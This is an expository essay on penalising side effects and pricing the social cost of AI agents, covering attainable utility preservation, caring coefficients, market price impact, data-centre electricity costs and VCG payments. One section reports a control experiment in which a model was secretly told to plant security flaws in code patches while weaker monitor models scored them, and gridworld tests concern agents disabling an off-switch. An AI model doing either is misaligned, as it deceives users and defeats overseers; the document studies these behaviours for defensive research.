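Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms in which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task and incurred a 2-point penalty, which it couldn't observe, if it caused a particular side effect. By default, the researchers used 30 auxiliary reward functions with random values, so these functions contained no information about which side effects mattered.

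| Gridworld | Side effect to avoid | Ordinary agent | AUP with planning | Model-free AUP | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Offset | Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
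| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

In a test that varied the number of random auxiliary goals, five were enough to discourage the side effect. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that the agent's prospects for different goals tend to rise and fall together. If those prospects were unrelated, the designers would presumably have had to draw an enormous number of goals before finding one that worked.

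Model-free AUP learns Q-values by trial and error and doesn't predict what will happen several steps ahead. It failed the off-switch test because it compares one action with one step of doing nothing. For example, an auxiliary goal might give 1 point for every step the agent stays switched on. At the discount rate in the experiments, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250 points. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although 250 points are at stake. The planning version avoided this mistake by simulating a longer stretch of inaction after each option, but it relied on a perfect model of its small world.

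The results are more informative about AUP's baseline and its use of absolute values than about its auxiliary goals. A version of AUP that penalised only losses failed the off-switch test, and a version whose baseline was never having acted failed the conveyor-belt test. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it made the same two design choices as AUP.

Random auxiliary goals were impractical in larger worlds because an agent would need far too much experience to learn their Q-values. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) moved AUP to SafeLife, a game with randomly generated levels in which patterns of cells grow and die and one disturbance can spread chaotically. In this game, an agent with a single auxiliary reward function left intact green cells that the ordinary agent disturbed. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*,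 Turner (2022) reported that the method worked in such environments with low overhead and without worsening task performance. Turner also wrote that the thesis does not present a way to reliably prevent agents from seeking power.

### Broken vases and price lists

An agent that knocks over a vase has used no computing time, electricity or floor space, so its price charge is zero. A designer could add the vase's replacement price to the list, but only after thinking of the vase. AUP can penalise the breakage without anyone mentioning vases, because breaking one makes the agent less able to achieve any auxiliary goal that requires an intact vase. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) apply the same idea by rewarding the agent for being able to complete possible future tasks. If the vase is broken, the agent can't get the reward for a later task such as putting flowers in it.

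Neither the price charge nor attainable utility preservation measures how much a vase matters to its owner. An heirloom and a cheap copy with the same shape and position could leave the agent able to do the same future tasks, so attainable utility preservation could treat breaking them the same way. Market prices at least distinguish an antique from a copy, if the designer has listed them, but they leave out what the heirloom means to the family.

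The measures also need very different information. AUP needs Q-values for its auxiliary goals, an action that counts as doing nothing and, to catch delayed effects, a model that can predict several steps ahead. Relative reachability needs still more, because it compares every pair of states. The price charge needs much less, but somebody outside the agent has to produce the prices, while AUP can work even where nothing has ever been bought or sold.

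### Counting other agents' returns

The method in *Be Considerate* rewards an agent for other agents' returns and doesn't depend on what the agent itself could do with a resource. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested it in Craft-World, a gridworld based on Minecraft. Two agents each have to collect wood and a hammer, build a box in a locked factory and leave. There is only one key. An agent loses a point for every step, and the caring coefficient sets how much the first agent's reward depends on the second agent's.

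| Caring coefficient | First agent's behaviour | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on the way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90. It therefore starts returning the key when the coefficient reaches 1/90, or about 0.011. When the coefficient is above 1, the first agent also gives up 8 points so that the second can gain 8, which leaves the total unchanged.

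The 90 points are the opportunity cost of keeping the key. No market provides that number, and a competitive price could hardly form with one key and two users. AUP might not capture the loss at all, because an agent that keeps the key can still open the factory later, and its own prospects may even be better than if it had put the key back.

A higher caring coefficient did not always lead to better results. In a version where the second agent arrived after the first had left, a high coefficient led the first agent to carry extra wood and a hammer to the factory for the second. The first agent gave up at least as much as the second would have given up by doing the work itself. In another test, three agents had to reach an exit, and the shortest path crossed a garden belonging to one of them. When the acting agent's coefficient for the owner was 10, it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which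 forced the third agent to take a longer route. The price charge has no setting that favours one person in this way, but it gives more influence to people with more money.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also proposed a variant that penalises losses to others but gives no credit for gains, and another that considers only whoever ends up worst off. They acknowledged that different agents may earn rewards on very different scales, so adding them up means little. In some cases the added reward gives the agent a reason never to finish, because finishing triggers the penalty for the state it leaves behind. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), which applies the same rewards to AI agents more generally, still lists that problem.

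### AUP since 2025

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) keeps AUP's comparison with a cautious default but replaces other parts of the formula to suit agents that can't observe everything around them. For each auxiliary goal, it calculates the expected score under the agent's beliefs about the state of the world before and after an action. The penalty is the absolute difference between the two scores, averaged over the goals.

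Nayebi also changed how the agent weighs the penalty against its task. The penalty ranks fourth among five objectives, below deferring to humans, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth, but above the task. Task reward has a fixed upper limit, and the weights are far enough apart that it can never outweigh the penalty. With a price charge, by contrast, an agent will use any amount of a resource if the reward is high enough, which is reasonable for computing hours but less so for off-switches. Nayebi's results are mathematical proofs, including bounds on the probability of failure when an agent has learned the objectives imperfectly.

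*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* made AUP practical for language-model agents by dropping the Q-values. Any numerical score can take their place, such as a smaller model's rating of how suspicious a piece of code looks. The penalty for an action is the sum of the absolute differences between its scores and those of a cautious default action. The weight λ then changes after every decision:

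λ(next) = λ(now) + η · (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the agent did something forbidden and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of violations the designer will tolerate, and η sets the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, each violation raises λ by 0.285 and each clean decision lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen clean decisions therefore cancel one violation, which is a rate of one violation in every twenty decisions.

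The main test used 300 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue, one each with high, medium and low effort. Half the time, Sonnet had a secret instruction to plant a security flaw in the high-effort patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the patches. Each copy saw only the issue, the patch and four random files from the project. The low-effort patch was the cautious default.

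| Rule for choosing a patch | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always low effort | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always high effort | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The violation rates stayed close to their targets, but this greatly reduced the useful work the system did. With a target of 5%, the system solved only 2.3 percentage points more issues than it would have by always choosing the low-effort patch. Part of the reduction may come from AUP's absolute values, which penalize a patch that the overseers rate above the default just as they penalize one rated below it.

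On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical actions, the loss of reward varied by game. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a target of 15% reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no clear loss of reward. In *Pendragon Rising*, a target of 10% reduced them from 30.0% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward.

A separate gridworld allowed a direct comparison with AUP's fixed weight. An agent had to cross a landscape full of wildlife in summer and nearly empty in winter. At similar violation rates of about 23%, the agent with the adjustable weight earned a total reward of 70, and the agent with the fixed weight earned 62. In one winter run, the fixed-weight agent waited for up to 33 steps in a row and visited 19 squares. The adjustable-weight agent visited 36 squares but did more harm, with a count of 55 animals against 19 for the fixed-weight agent.

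A market price would also restrict the agent more in summer if the agent had to pay for something that became scarce then. Other buyers could push the price up before the agent did any damage, whereas λ rises only after someone has reported a violation. That delay makes the λ method a poor fit for very rare catastrophes, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* acknowledges. The method also assumes that the default action is harmless. It accepts any score, so a designer could include the price charge among the overseers' scores, but the absolute value would then penalise a plan for using fewer resources than the default.

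## When the agent is large enough to move prices

An agent that takes 40 of the pool's 100 computing hours is no longer a price-taker, because it raises the price from $2 to $6. The other users lose the area under their demand curve between 60 hours and 100:

V(100) − V(60) = $700 − $540 = $160

At the old price, the price charge is 40 × $2 = $80, half the $160 loss. At the new price it is 40 × $6 = $240, 50% more than the loss. Neither matches the loss because the 40 hours differed in value to the other users, from $2 for the least valuable hour to $6 for the most valuable. The $160 is also the agent's Clarke payment, which is what others could have achieved without the agent minus what they achieve with it present.

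The average of the two prices gives the right answer, 40 × $4 = $160. Along a straight demand curve, the value of the hours that other users give up rises evenly from $2 to $6, so the average hour is worth $4. An auditor therefore needs only the quantity and the two prices. The rule still works if the pool's owner adds machines in response to the higher price, provided the supply curve is also straight. Some of the agent's hours then come from other users and some from new production, and the average cost of each group is halfway between the two prices.

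### When demand is curved

Real demand curves are rarely straight. The table shows three curves that pass through the same two points, $2 at 100 hours and $6 at 60 hours.

| Demand curve | Value the others lose | Charge at the average price |
|---|---|---|
| Bowed inward, P proportional to 1/Q^2.15 | $139 | $160 |
| Straight, P = 12 − 0.1Q | $160 | $160 |
| Bowed outward, P = 8.25 − 0.000625Q² | $167 | $160 |

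The average price overstates the loss on the inward curve, because a few of the 40 hours were worth nearly $6 but most were worth much less. On the outward curve, it understates the loss by only $7. The loss must lie between $80 and $240 on any demand curve that slopes downward, so an auditor who doesn't know the curve can at least report that range.

Tracking the price during the purchase narrows the range. Suppose the agent buys ten hours at a time and the price is recorded after each purchase. Averaging each pair of neighbouring prices gives a charge of about $140 on the inward curve, only about a dollar too much. This works only if the market settles between purchases. If users expect the agent's purchase and buy early, the old price already includes some of the agent's effect.

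### Who loses when the price rises

The agent's purchase also moves money between the other users and the pool's owner. Suppose again that the owner has no running costs.

| Effect of buying 40 hours at $6 | Change |
|---|---|
| Users pay $4 more for each of the 60 hours they keep | −$240 |
| Users give up 40 hours worth $160, which used to cost them $80 | −$80 |
| The owner collects $600 instead of $200 | +$400 |
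| Everyone except the agent | +$80 |

The laboratories and studios lose $320, twice the value of the computing they gave up. Three quarters of that loss comes from hours they still buy, because they now pay three times as much to run the same jobs on the same machines. This is a pecuniary externality, a gain or loss to third parties that reaches them only through a change in prices.

Small purchases have pecuniary effects too. The philosopher Wilkinson (2022), in *Market Harms and Market Benefits*, derived a formula for the money that a small purchase shifts from other buyers to sellers:

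A ≈ S / (eₛ + |e_d|)

Here S is the amount spent, and the elasticities eₛ and e_d are the percentage changes in the quantity supplied and demanded when the price rises by 1%. The pool's supply is fixed, so eₛ is zero, and at a price of $2 the demand elasticity is 0.2 in size. Each dollar the agent spends therefore shifts about $5 from other users to the owner, which matches the roughly $10 shift from a single $2 hour. A smaller purchase moves the price less, but the transfer per dollar spent stays the same.

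A shop rarely changes its prices because someone buys one more apple. Wilkinson replied that if a seller raises the price only after every thousandth extra apple, each buyer has a one in a thousand chance of causing a rise a thousand times larger. The expected transfer is the same as if every extra apple raised the price slightly. For quinoa, Wilkinson calculated that $10 of spending costs other consumers at least $13.90 in expectation and gives producers the same amount.

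Economists usually treat such losses as transfers and don't count them as waste, because no deal to prevent them would leave everyone better off. The pool's users, for example, would pay up to $320 to keep the agent away, but the owner would want at least $400 to turn it down. The neighbours of a smoky factory, by contrast, might be able to pay it to stop and leave everyone better off. If the laboratories and studios owned the pool jointly, they would receive the $400 themselves and end up $80 ahead.

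### When a price change causes real waste

Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that this defence of pecuniary externalities generally fails when information is imperfect or markets are incomplete. In an incomplete market, people can't buy some of the contracts they want, such as insurance against a price rise. A price change can then do more than transfer money between people. For example, it may tighten a borrowing limit and stop a worthwhile project. They found that a government could usually choose taxes and subsidies that made everyone better off, although it would need a lot of information to choose them well.

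Suppose nobody knows in January whether the agent will want 40 hours in June. If it does, the laboratories will lose money and the pool's owner will gain. Both would prefer a steadier income, so the owner could promise a rebate in June in return for a slightly higher price all year. If nobody can write or enforce that contract, the agent's arrival exposes both to a risk they would have paid to avoid, and the price of an hour doesn't include that cost.

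Borrowing can spread the damage. Suppose a studio has pledged its computers as security for a loan, and an agent sells a thousand similar machines at once. The price of used computers falls, the lender demands repayment, and the studio has to sell its machines, which lowers the price further. The studio may abandon a film that would have made money, even though the agent took nothing from the studio.

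Automation could cause another kind of damage through prices. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, modelled an industry whose firms each decide how many workers to replace with AI. Replacing a worker saves the firm s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. But workers who lose income spend less, which lowers the price of the industry's output and costs all its firms together ℓ in revenue. With N firms of equal size, the firm that automated bears only ℓ/N of that loss. The number k describes how quickly tasks become harder to automate. When both answers lie between zero and full automation, the shares of tasks that firms automate are:

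Each firm acting alone: (s − ℓ/N) / k

Best for all firms together: (s − ℓ) / k

Suppose a worker costs $100 and AI costs $30, so s is $70. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and other jobs or benefits replace 30% of lost wages, so ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35. If there are five firms and k is $100, each firm automates 63% of its tasks, although they would all earn more if each automated 35%. Averaged over all the original jobs, including those replaced, automation raises profit by $2.21 per job at 63%, compared with $6.13 at 35%. No firm gains by stopping earlier on its own, even with perfect foresight. As the number of firms grows, automation approaches 70% and the gain in profit shrinks to zero.

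Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concluded that workers and owners both lose, so the damage isn't simply a transfer from one group to the other. They found that a universal basic income or a tax on capital income wouldn't correct it, because neither changes what a firm gains by automating one more task. A tax on each automated task would correct it if the tax equalled the revenue that the firm's rivals lose, which is $28 in this example.

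The model is more convincing about firms hurting one another than about a loss to society. Its total includes profits and wages but not what buyers save, and in the basic version the industry sells the same output at a lower price. The basic version also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas still found too much automation when they relaxed that assumption.

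The price charge would include none of this effect. An agent that replaces $100 of labour with $30 of computing lowers its price charge by $70, and the $35 of lost spending is not on its list of resources.

### The dispute over market harms

Even if a price rise wastes nothing, the people who pay more may have a moral complaint. Philosophers and business ethicists have disagreed about this in recent work. In *Should market harms be an exception to the Harm Principle?*, Richard Endörfer started from John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may use force against people only to prevent harm to others. Many of the principle's supporters assume that it permits free trade even when trade leaves someone much worse off. Endörfer argued that they have no good reason to treat losses through the market differently from other harms.

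Kogelmann and Carroll (2024), in *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities*, replied that a loss counts as a harm in Mill's sense only if it violates a right. In Endörfer's example, Ann sells apples at a weekly market until a company opens a cheaper pear stand beside her. Kogelmann and Carroll argued that Ann can't have a right to be free of competition, because the company would have the same right and her stall would violate it. *JS Mill and market harms* instead reads Mill as saying that the state may in principle interfere to prevent market harms but does better, on the whole, to leave markets alone.

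Endörfer and Larue, in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, criticised an approach to business ethics that derives a company's duties from the goal of efficient markets. They argued that following those duties doesn't rule out significant harms, even under perfect competition. In the pool, for example, the 40 hours may go to the buyer who values them most, and a laboratory that needed them may still have to close.

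Wilkinson argued that ordinary shoppers sometimes have a duty to consider these effects, particularly when a purchase moves money between rich and poor people. Philosophers who dismiss market harms tend to use examples such as a swimming race, where the stakes are low and each competitor is trying to beat the others, but someone who needs an expensive staple food isn't competing in that way. Wilkinson applied the duty mainly to choices where the buyer is nearly indifferent, such as between two foods that cost the same and taste equally good.

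Kogelmann and Carroll answered that the effects often don't last. High prices attract new suppliers. When quinoa became expensive, farmers began growing it in the United States, and the price later fell back. High prices also encourage substitutes, which can ruin the producers who gained at first. In sixteenth-century England, expensive timber encouraged the development of coal as a fuel.

That reply is stronger when supply has time to respond, so it works better for crops than for a computing pool over a weekend, when nobody can build more machines. Reporting both the $160 of lost use and the $320 loss to users would let readers see the transfer without settling the moral dispute.

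### Holding back demand

So far the agent has taken 40 hours regardless of price. Now suppose each hour is worth $8 to it. If it buys x hours, the price is 2 + 0.1x dollars. An agent that ignored its effect on the price would keep buying until the price reached $8, at 60 hours.

An agent that understands its effect on the price stops much earlier. Each extra hour raises the price of all the hours it buys, so the total bill for x hours is 2x + 0.1x², and one more hour adds 2 + 0.2x. This added cost reaches $8 at 30 hours.

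| | Ignores its effect on price | Allows for its effect on price |
|---|---|---|
| Hours bought | 60 | 30 |
| Price per hour | $8 | $5 |
| Agent's gain after paying | $0 | $90 |
| Value the others lose | $300 | $105 |
| Agent's value minus the others' loss | $180 | $135 |

Economists call a market with one dominant buyer a monopsony. The standard example is an employer that hires fewer people than it could use, because hiring more would mean raising everyone's pay. In the pool, the next hour is worth $8 to the agent and about $5 to anyone else, but the agent doesn't buy it. Buying fewer hours than it could use reduces total value by $45.

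The $5 price understates what the agent gains from the hours, but not what others lose. Thirty hours at $5 come to $150, which is more than the actual loss of $105. The agent has the same incentive if it pays nothing and its designers subtract a charge at the final price from its reward, so it would still stop at 30 hours. If they charged a fixed $2 an hour instead, it would take all 100.

The price can understate the loss when another large buyer bids for fewer units than it wants. Suppose two machines are for sale in an auction, and each winner pays the highest losing bid. A studio values each machine at $10, and the agent wants only one, for which it bids its full value of $6. If the studio bids $10 for each machine, it wins both at $6 each and gains $8. If it bids for only one, no losing bid remains, so the price is zero and the studio gains $10. The agent then pays nothing for a machine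 that the studio values at $10.

The agent gets the other machine at a price charge of zero, although the studio would have got $10 of use from it. Bidding for less to keep the price down is called demand reduction. Because of it, a low price in a market with a few large bidders is poor evidence that nobody else wanted the resource. An agent that profits from a low charge would also have a reason to encourage other bidders to hold back.

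A seller's market power can cause the opposite error. If a dominant supplier charges $10 for a service that costs $3 to provide, the price can overstate by $7 what other people give up when an agent uses it. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, modelled an AI supplier that sets its prices strategically and found conditions in which workers lose twice, first when cheap AI displaces them and again when the supplier raises its price.

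Financial markets provide unusually good measurements of how purchases move prices, because exchanges record every trade. A common rule for large orders is:

price change ≈ Y · σ · √(order size / daily volume)

Here σ is the price's typical daily movement, and Y is a number close to 1. If a share typically moves by 2% a day, buying 1% of a day's volume raises its price by about 0.2%. Buying 4% raises it by about 0.4%, so an order four times as large has only twice the effect. Yuki Sato and Kiyoshi Kanazawa tested the rule on eight years of trading data from the Tokyo Stock Exchange and found that it fitted very closely.

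When an order is filled steadily, the buyer pays an average of two thirds of the final price rise on each share under the square-root rule, compared with half under the pool's straight-line rule. But part of the rise happens because other traders suspect the buyer knows something and raise their estimates of what the share is worth. Price impact in shares therefore does not directly measure the uses that other people gave up.

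### Data centres and electricity prices

Computing demand has raised prices for everyone else in the electricity market run by PJM, a US grid operator covering 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM pays power plant owners to have capacity available in a future year, and normally buys that capacity three years ahead using a demand forecast. The capacity price rose more than ninefold in one auction and has stayed high, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a report published by the state of New Jersey.

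The table lists those prices alongside estimates by PJM's independent market monitor of how much data centres added to the auctions' total cost. The trade publications RTO Insider and Utility Dive reported the estimates. The figures for 2026/27 are the four-auction total minus the figures for the other years.

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Cost that the monitor attributed to data centres |
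|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $9.3 billion of $14.7 billion (63%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (capped) | $7.3 billion of $16.1 billion (45%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (capped) | $6.5 billion of $16.4 billion (40%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (capped) | $6.3 billion of $16.4 billion (38%) |

To isolate the effect of data centres, the monitor ran alternative scenarios for the auctions and compared the results with and without data-centre demand. This is much better than attributing the whole increase since 2024/25 to AI, and it resembles comparing the computing pool with and without the agent. But it doesn't separate AI from the other computing that data centres do.

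The $6.3 billion is also an increase in what the auction pays, so it corresponds to the $400 the pool's owner gained, not to the $160 of lost use. Much of it is a transfer from electricity customers to power plant owners. PJM (2026) adds that the $16.4 billion total doesn't equal customers' full cost, because some have their own supply or long-term contracts that protect them from the auction price.

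Most of the effect comes from data centres that don't exist yet. Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in the 2027/28 auction related to data centres that companies had not built but might open in time. Customers will therefore pay more even if the forecast demand never arrives. A price charge based on the electricity an agent uses would be zero for a data centre that never opens.

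Some of that cost could be real waste. If an owner cancels a data centre after a power company has built plants or lines for it, the steel and labour have been used for nothing, and other customers may have to pay. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, treat the resulting rise in residents' bills as an externality that a tax might correct. They describe an Ohio rule that makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. PJM's monitor has proposed a separate auction, with 15-year contracts, for data centres that can't supply their own power.

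In November 2026 the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

The caps on the last three prices make those prices a poor measure of scarcity. Without the cap, the price for 2027/28 would have been $529.80, according to PJM figures in Calpine Solutions' *PJM's 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Clears at the FERC-Approved Price Cap* (2025). The actual price was 37% lower. The cap protects customers from part of the transfer, but a charge based on the capped price would understate how scarce capacity had become.

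Data centres were not the only cause of higher prices. A September 2026 study for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission also cited electrification, the retirement of old power plants and the slow arrival of new ones. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) mainly blamed the design of PJM's auctions and how it models supply and demand. They rebuilt PJM's main planning model and estimated that its errors cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027.

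These explanations can overlap. Suppose the computing pool has the inward-bowed demand curve, the agent takes 20 hours and a breakdown removes another 20. The price rises from $2 to $6. Without the agent it would have been $3.23, so the agent seems responsible for $2.77 of the $4 increase. By the same calculation, so does the breakdown. Together these shares exceed the whole increase, because each loss of hours raised the price more than it would have alone. Similarly, data centres in PJM might have added far less to the cost if new power plants had arrived sooner. The figure of $29.4 billion over four auctions estimates their effect under the conditions that actually held.

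The effect on the overall price of power is smaller than one might expect from the capacity figures. Monitoring Analytics (2026), PJM's market monitor, found that capacity costs rose by 207.1% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 but still made up only 17.1% of the total cost of wholesale power, and that data centres did not cause all of the increase. Data centres' effect on capacity costs accounted for 9% of the wholesale price through July, or $10.48 per megawatt-hour (Utility Dive, 2026). That figure excludes any effect on the price of the electricity itself or on transmission costs.

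### Memory chips

AI demand has also raised the price of memory chips, partly because chipmakers moved production towards the high-bandwidth memory used with AI processors. That left less capacity for the memory in ordinary computers and phones. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Samsung had raised the price of some server memory by up to 60% since September. A 32-gigabyte module went from $149 to $239, and memory prices kept rising into early 2026.

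The 60% figure compares prices before and after a two-month period, so it includes the effects of everything else that changed in that time, such as buyers stocking up because they feared worse shortages. PJM's monitor could calculate what an auction would have cost without data centres because the auction has fixed rules and recorded bids, but memory makers sell much of their output through private contracts. To estimate AI's share of the increase, a researcher would have to work out how much memory other customers would have bought at each price, and how much the factories would have produced for them without AI demand.

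## Charging the exact loss instead of the price

When an agent takes 40 of the pool's 100 computing hours, neither the old price nor the new one gives the $160 that the other users lose. A designer could charge the $160 directly, but would first have to learn what the hours were worth to the laboratories and studios, which may have reasons to misreport it. A laboratory that can keep its hours by claiming they are worth $50 each will probably do so. Market prices don't remove this problem. As Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti (2022) note, critics have long complained that people have no incentive to reveal the values needed to set market-clearing prices.

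The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism does give them an incentive. It is a set of rules for making a decision based on people's reports and setting what each person pays. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed it in separate papers between 1961 and 1973.

### How the mechanism works

Each agent i first reports a value vᵢ(a), in dollars, for every possible outcome a. The mechanism then selects the outcome a* with the greatest total reported value. Finally, each agent pays its Clarke payment:

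pᵢ = max_b Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(b) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a*)

The first term is the others' greatest possible value without agent i, and the second is their value with it.

The simplest case is an auction for one machine. If one bidder values it at $100 and the other at $90, the first wins and pays $90, the value the other bidder would have received without the winner. The winner gains $10. The loser pays nothing because they caused no one else a loss. This is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

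Now suppose an agent values each of its first 40 hours in the pool at $8 and has no use for any more. The other users would value a sixty-first hour at only about $6, so total value is greatest when the agent gets all 40. The value the others get falls from $700 to $540, so the agent pays $160. The hours are worth $320 to the agent, so it gains $160.

To see why truthful reports are best, write down agent i's gain, its true value minus its payment, when the mechanism selects outcome a:

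vᵢ(a) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a) − max_b Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(b)

The last term doesn't depend on anything agent i reports. The agent therefore wants whichever outcome has the greatest sum of its own true value and the others' reported values. The mechanism selects the outcome with the greatest sum of reported values, so if agent i reports truthfully, it gets the outcome it wants, whatever the others report.

The payment also removes the agent's reason to ask for fewer hours than it wants. An agent that valued every hour at $8 and paid the market price bought only 30 hours, to keep the price down. Under VCG it would get 60 hours, pay $300 and gain $180. If it pretended to want only 30, it would pay $105 and gain $135. Asking for more hours no longer makes the earlier ones more expensive, because the agent pays for each hour what that hour was worth to someone else.

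Clarke's payment belongs to a larger family, in which the first term can be any function of the other agents' reports, since agent i can't affect it. In *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham present Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont's theorem that if agents might have any preferences, no payment rule outside this family both selects the best outcome and makes truthful reporting the best policy for everyone. The designers could instead pay the 40-hour agent the $540 that the others end up with. Its incentives would be the same as when it is charged $160, because the two sums differ by $700 whatever it reports. But an auditor can learn how much the others lost only from Clarke's version.

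### When the payment equals the price

Once the others are down to 60 hours, the price is $6 an hour, while the agent's Clarke payment is $4 an hour. The gap narrows as the buyers become smaller. The table divides the same 40 hours equally among different numbers of agents, each of which values its share at $8 an hour and wants no more.

| Number of agents | Hours each | Clarke payment each | Payment per hour | Total paid |
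|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | $160 | $4.00 | $160 |
| 2 | 20 | $100 | $5.00 | $200 |
| 4 | 10 | $55 | $5.50 | $220 |
| 40 | 1 | $5.95 | $5.95 | $238 |

An agent that takes one hour displaces only the next-best use of that hour, which is worth almost exactly the market price. The total payment rises even though the other users lose $160 in every row. Each agent's payment is based on comparing the present situation with one in which only that agent leaves, so every agent pays as if it had arrived last.

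Clarke payments therefore don't add up to the effect of a group. If a retailer runs 40 copies of one program, the copies pay $238 in total when treated as separate agents and $160 when treated as a single agent. The formula doesn't determine which treatment is right, so somebody has to decide.

Gul and Stacchetti (1999), in *Walrasian Equilibrium with Gross Substitutes*, proved that for goods that can't be divided, a buyer's Clarke payment is never more than the buyer's purchases would cost at the lowest competitive prices. In the auction for one machine, the two are equal. Any price from $90 to $100 would leave exactly one willing buyer, so the lowest competitive price is $90, the same as the Clarke payment.

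In another of their examples, two buyers compete for three identical objects. Each values one object at $10, two at $18 and three at $20. The best division gives one buyer a single object and the other buyer two, and the only competitive price is $8 per object. But if each buyer is charged the exact loss to the other, the buyer with one object pays only $2, because a third object would be worth $2 to the other buyer. The buyer with two pays $10 instead of $16. Each payment is low because, when one buyer leaves, only one other person remains to use the objects.

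Gul and Stacchetti showed that this gap disappears if enough copies of the whole economy are combined. If the original economy has m objects, m + 1 copies are always enough, provided that the goods are substitutes, meaning that raising the price of one never makes a buyer give up another whose price has not changed. In the example, two copies are enough. Together they have six objects and four buyers, and if one buyer leaves, each freed object is worth $8 to another buyer.

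After paying, an agent in a VCG mechanism is left with its social marginal product, the total value that everyone has with the agent present minus the total without it. For the agent with 40 hours, that is $860 − $700 = $160. Makowski and Ostroy had already found that perfect competition rewards people in the same way, because competition is so strong that nobody can get more or less than they add. VCG therefore gives people the same incentives as a perfectly competitive market, even though economists designed it for situations where markets perform poorly.

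On this view, charging a small agent the market price gives it good incentives because the charge is almost the same as its Clarke payment. The price-taking rule that Lange wanted to impose on large state enterprises doesn't match Clarke payments this closely. A manager who obeys the rule pays the right amount for the last unit but the wrong amount for all the earlier ones.

### Charging agents at every step

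An AI agent usually makes a long series of decisions, and today's may cost somebody something next week. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, adapted VCG to this case. Their agents use reinforcement learning, which means that they learn from rewards which actions work. At each time step:

1. Every agent submits a value for each joint action, meaning each combination of things the agents could do.
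2. The mechanism selects the joint action with the greatest total value.
3. The environment returns an observation and a reward to each agent.
4. Each agent pays its Clarke payment for that step, which is subtracted from its reward.

Agents must therefore put a value on an action whose consequences continue after the current step. Ng and colleagues considered two agents at the entrance to a tunnel wide enough for only one. The treasure at the end is worth 100 to the first agent and 90 to the second. The result depends on whether the agents subtract the payment they expect to make from the value they report.

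| Who subtracts the expected payment | First agent's report | Second agent's report | Who enters | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 90 | First | 90 |
| Only the first | 10 | 90 | Second | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 0 | First | 0 |

The wrong agent enters in the middle row. In the last row the right agent enters, but the charge is misleading because the first agent pays nothing even though the second has lost a treasure worth 90 to it.

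Ng and colleagues settled on a rule that subtracts payments expected at later steps but not the payment for the current one:

value of an action now = expected rewards − expected later payments

Both terms assume that the mechanism will keep choosing the joint action with the greatest total value. In the tunnel there are no later payments, so the reports are 100 and 90.

Another of their examples shows why later payments matter. A factory can make one perishable item now and one at the next step. Two buyers who value an item at 100 and 80 are already waiting, and a third, who values it at 60, will arrive at the next step. The first two will get the items. If the buyer at 100 goes first, the buyer at 80 can still have the second item but will have to pay 60 for displacing the third buyer. It therefore values this outcome at 20, compared with 80 for going first. The first buyer's Clarke payment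 is the difference, 60.

That is the right charge, because the third buyer would have had an item worth 60 if the first had stayed away. If the reports had left out later payments, the second buyer would have reported 80 with or without the first, since it expects to get an item either way, and the first buyer would have paid nothing. Including later payments lets the mechanism charge the first buyer for a loss to a buyer who has not yet arrived.

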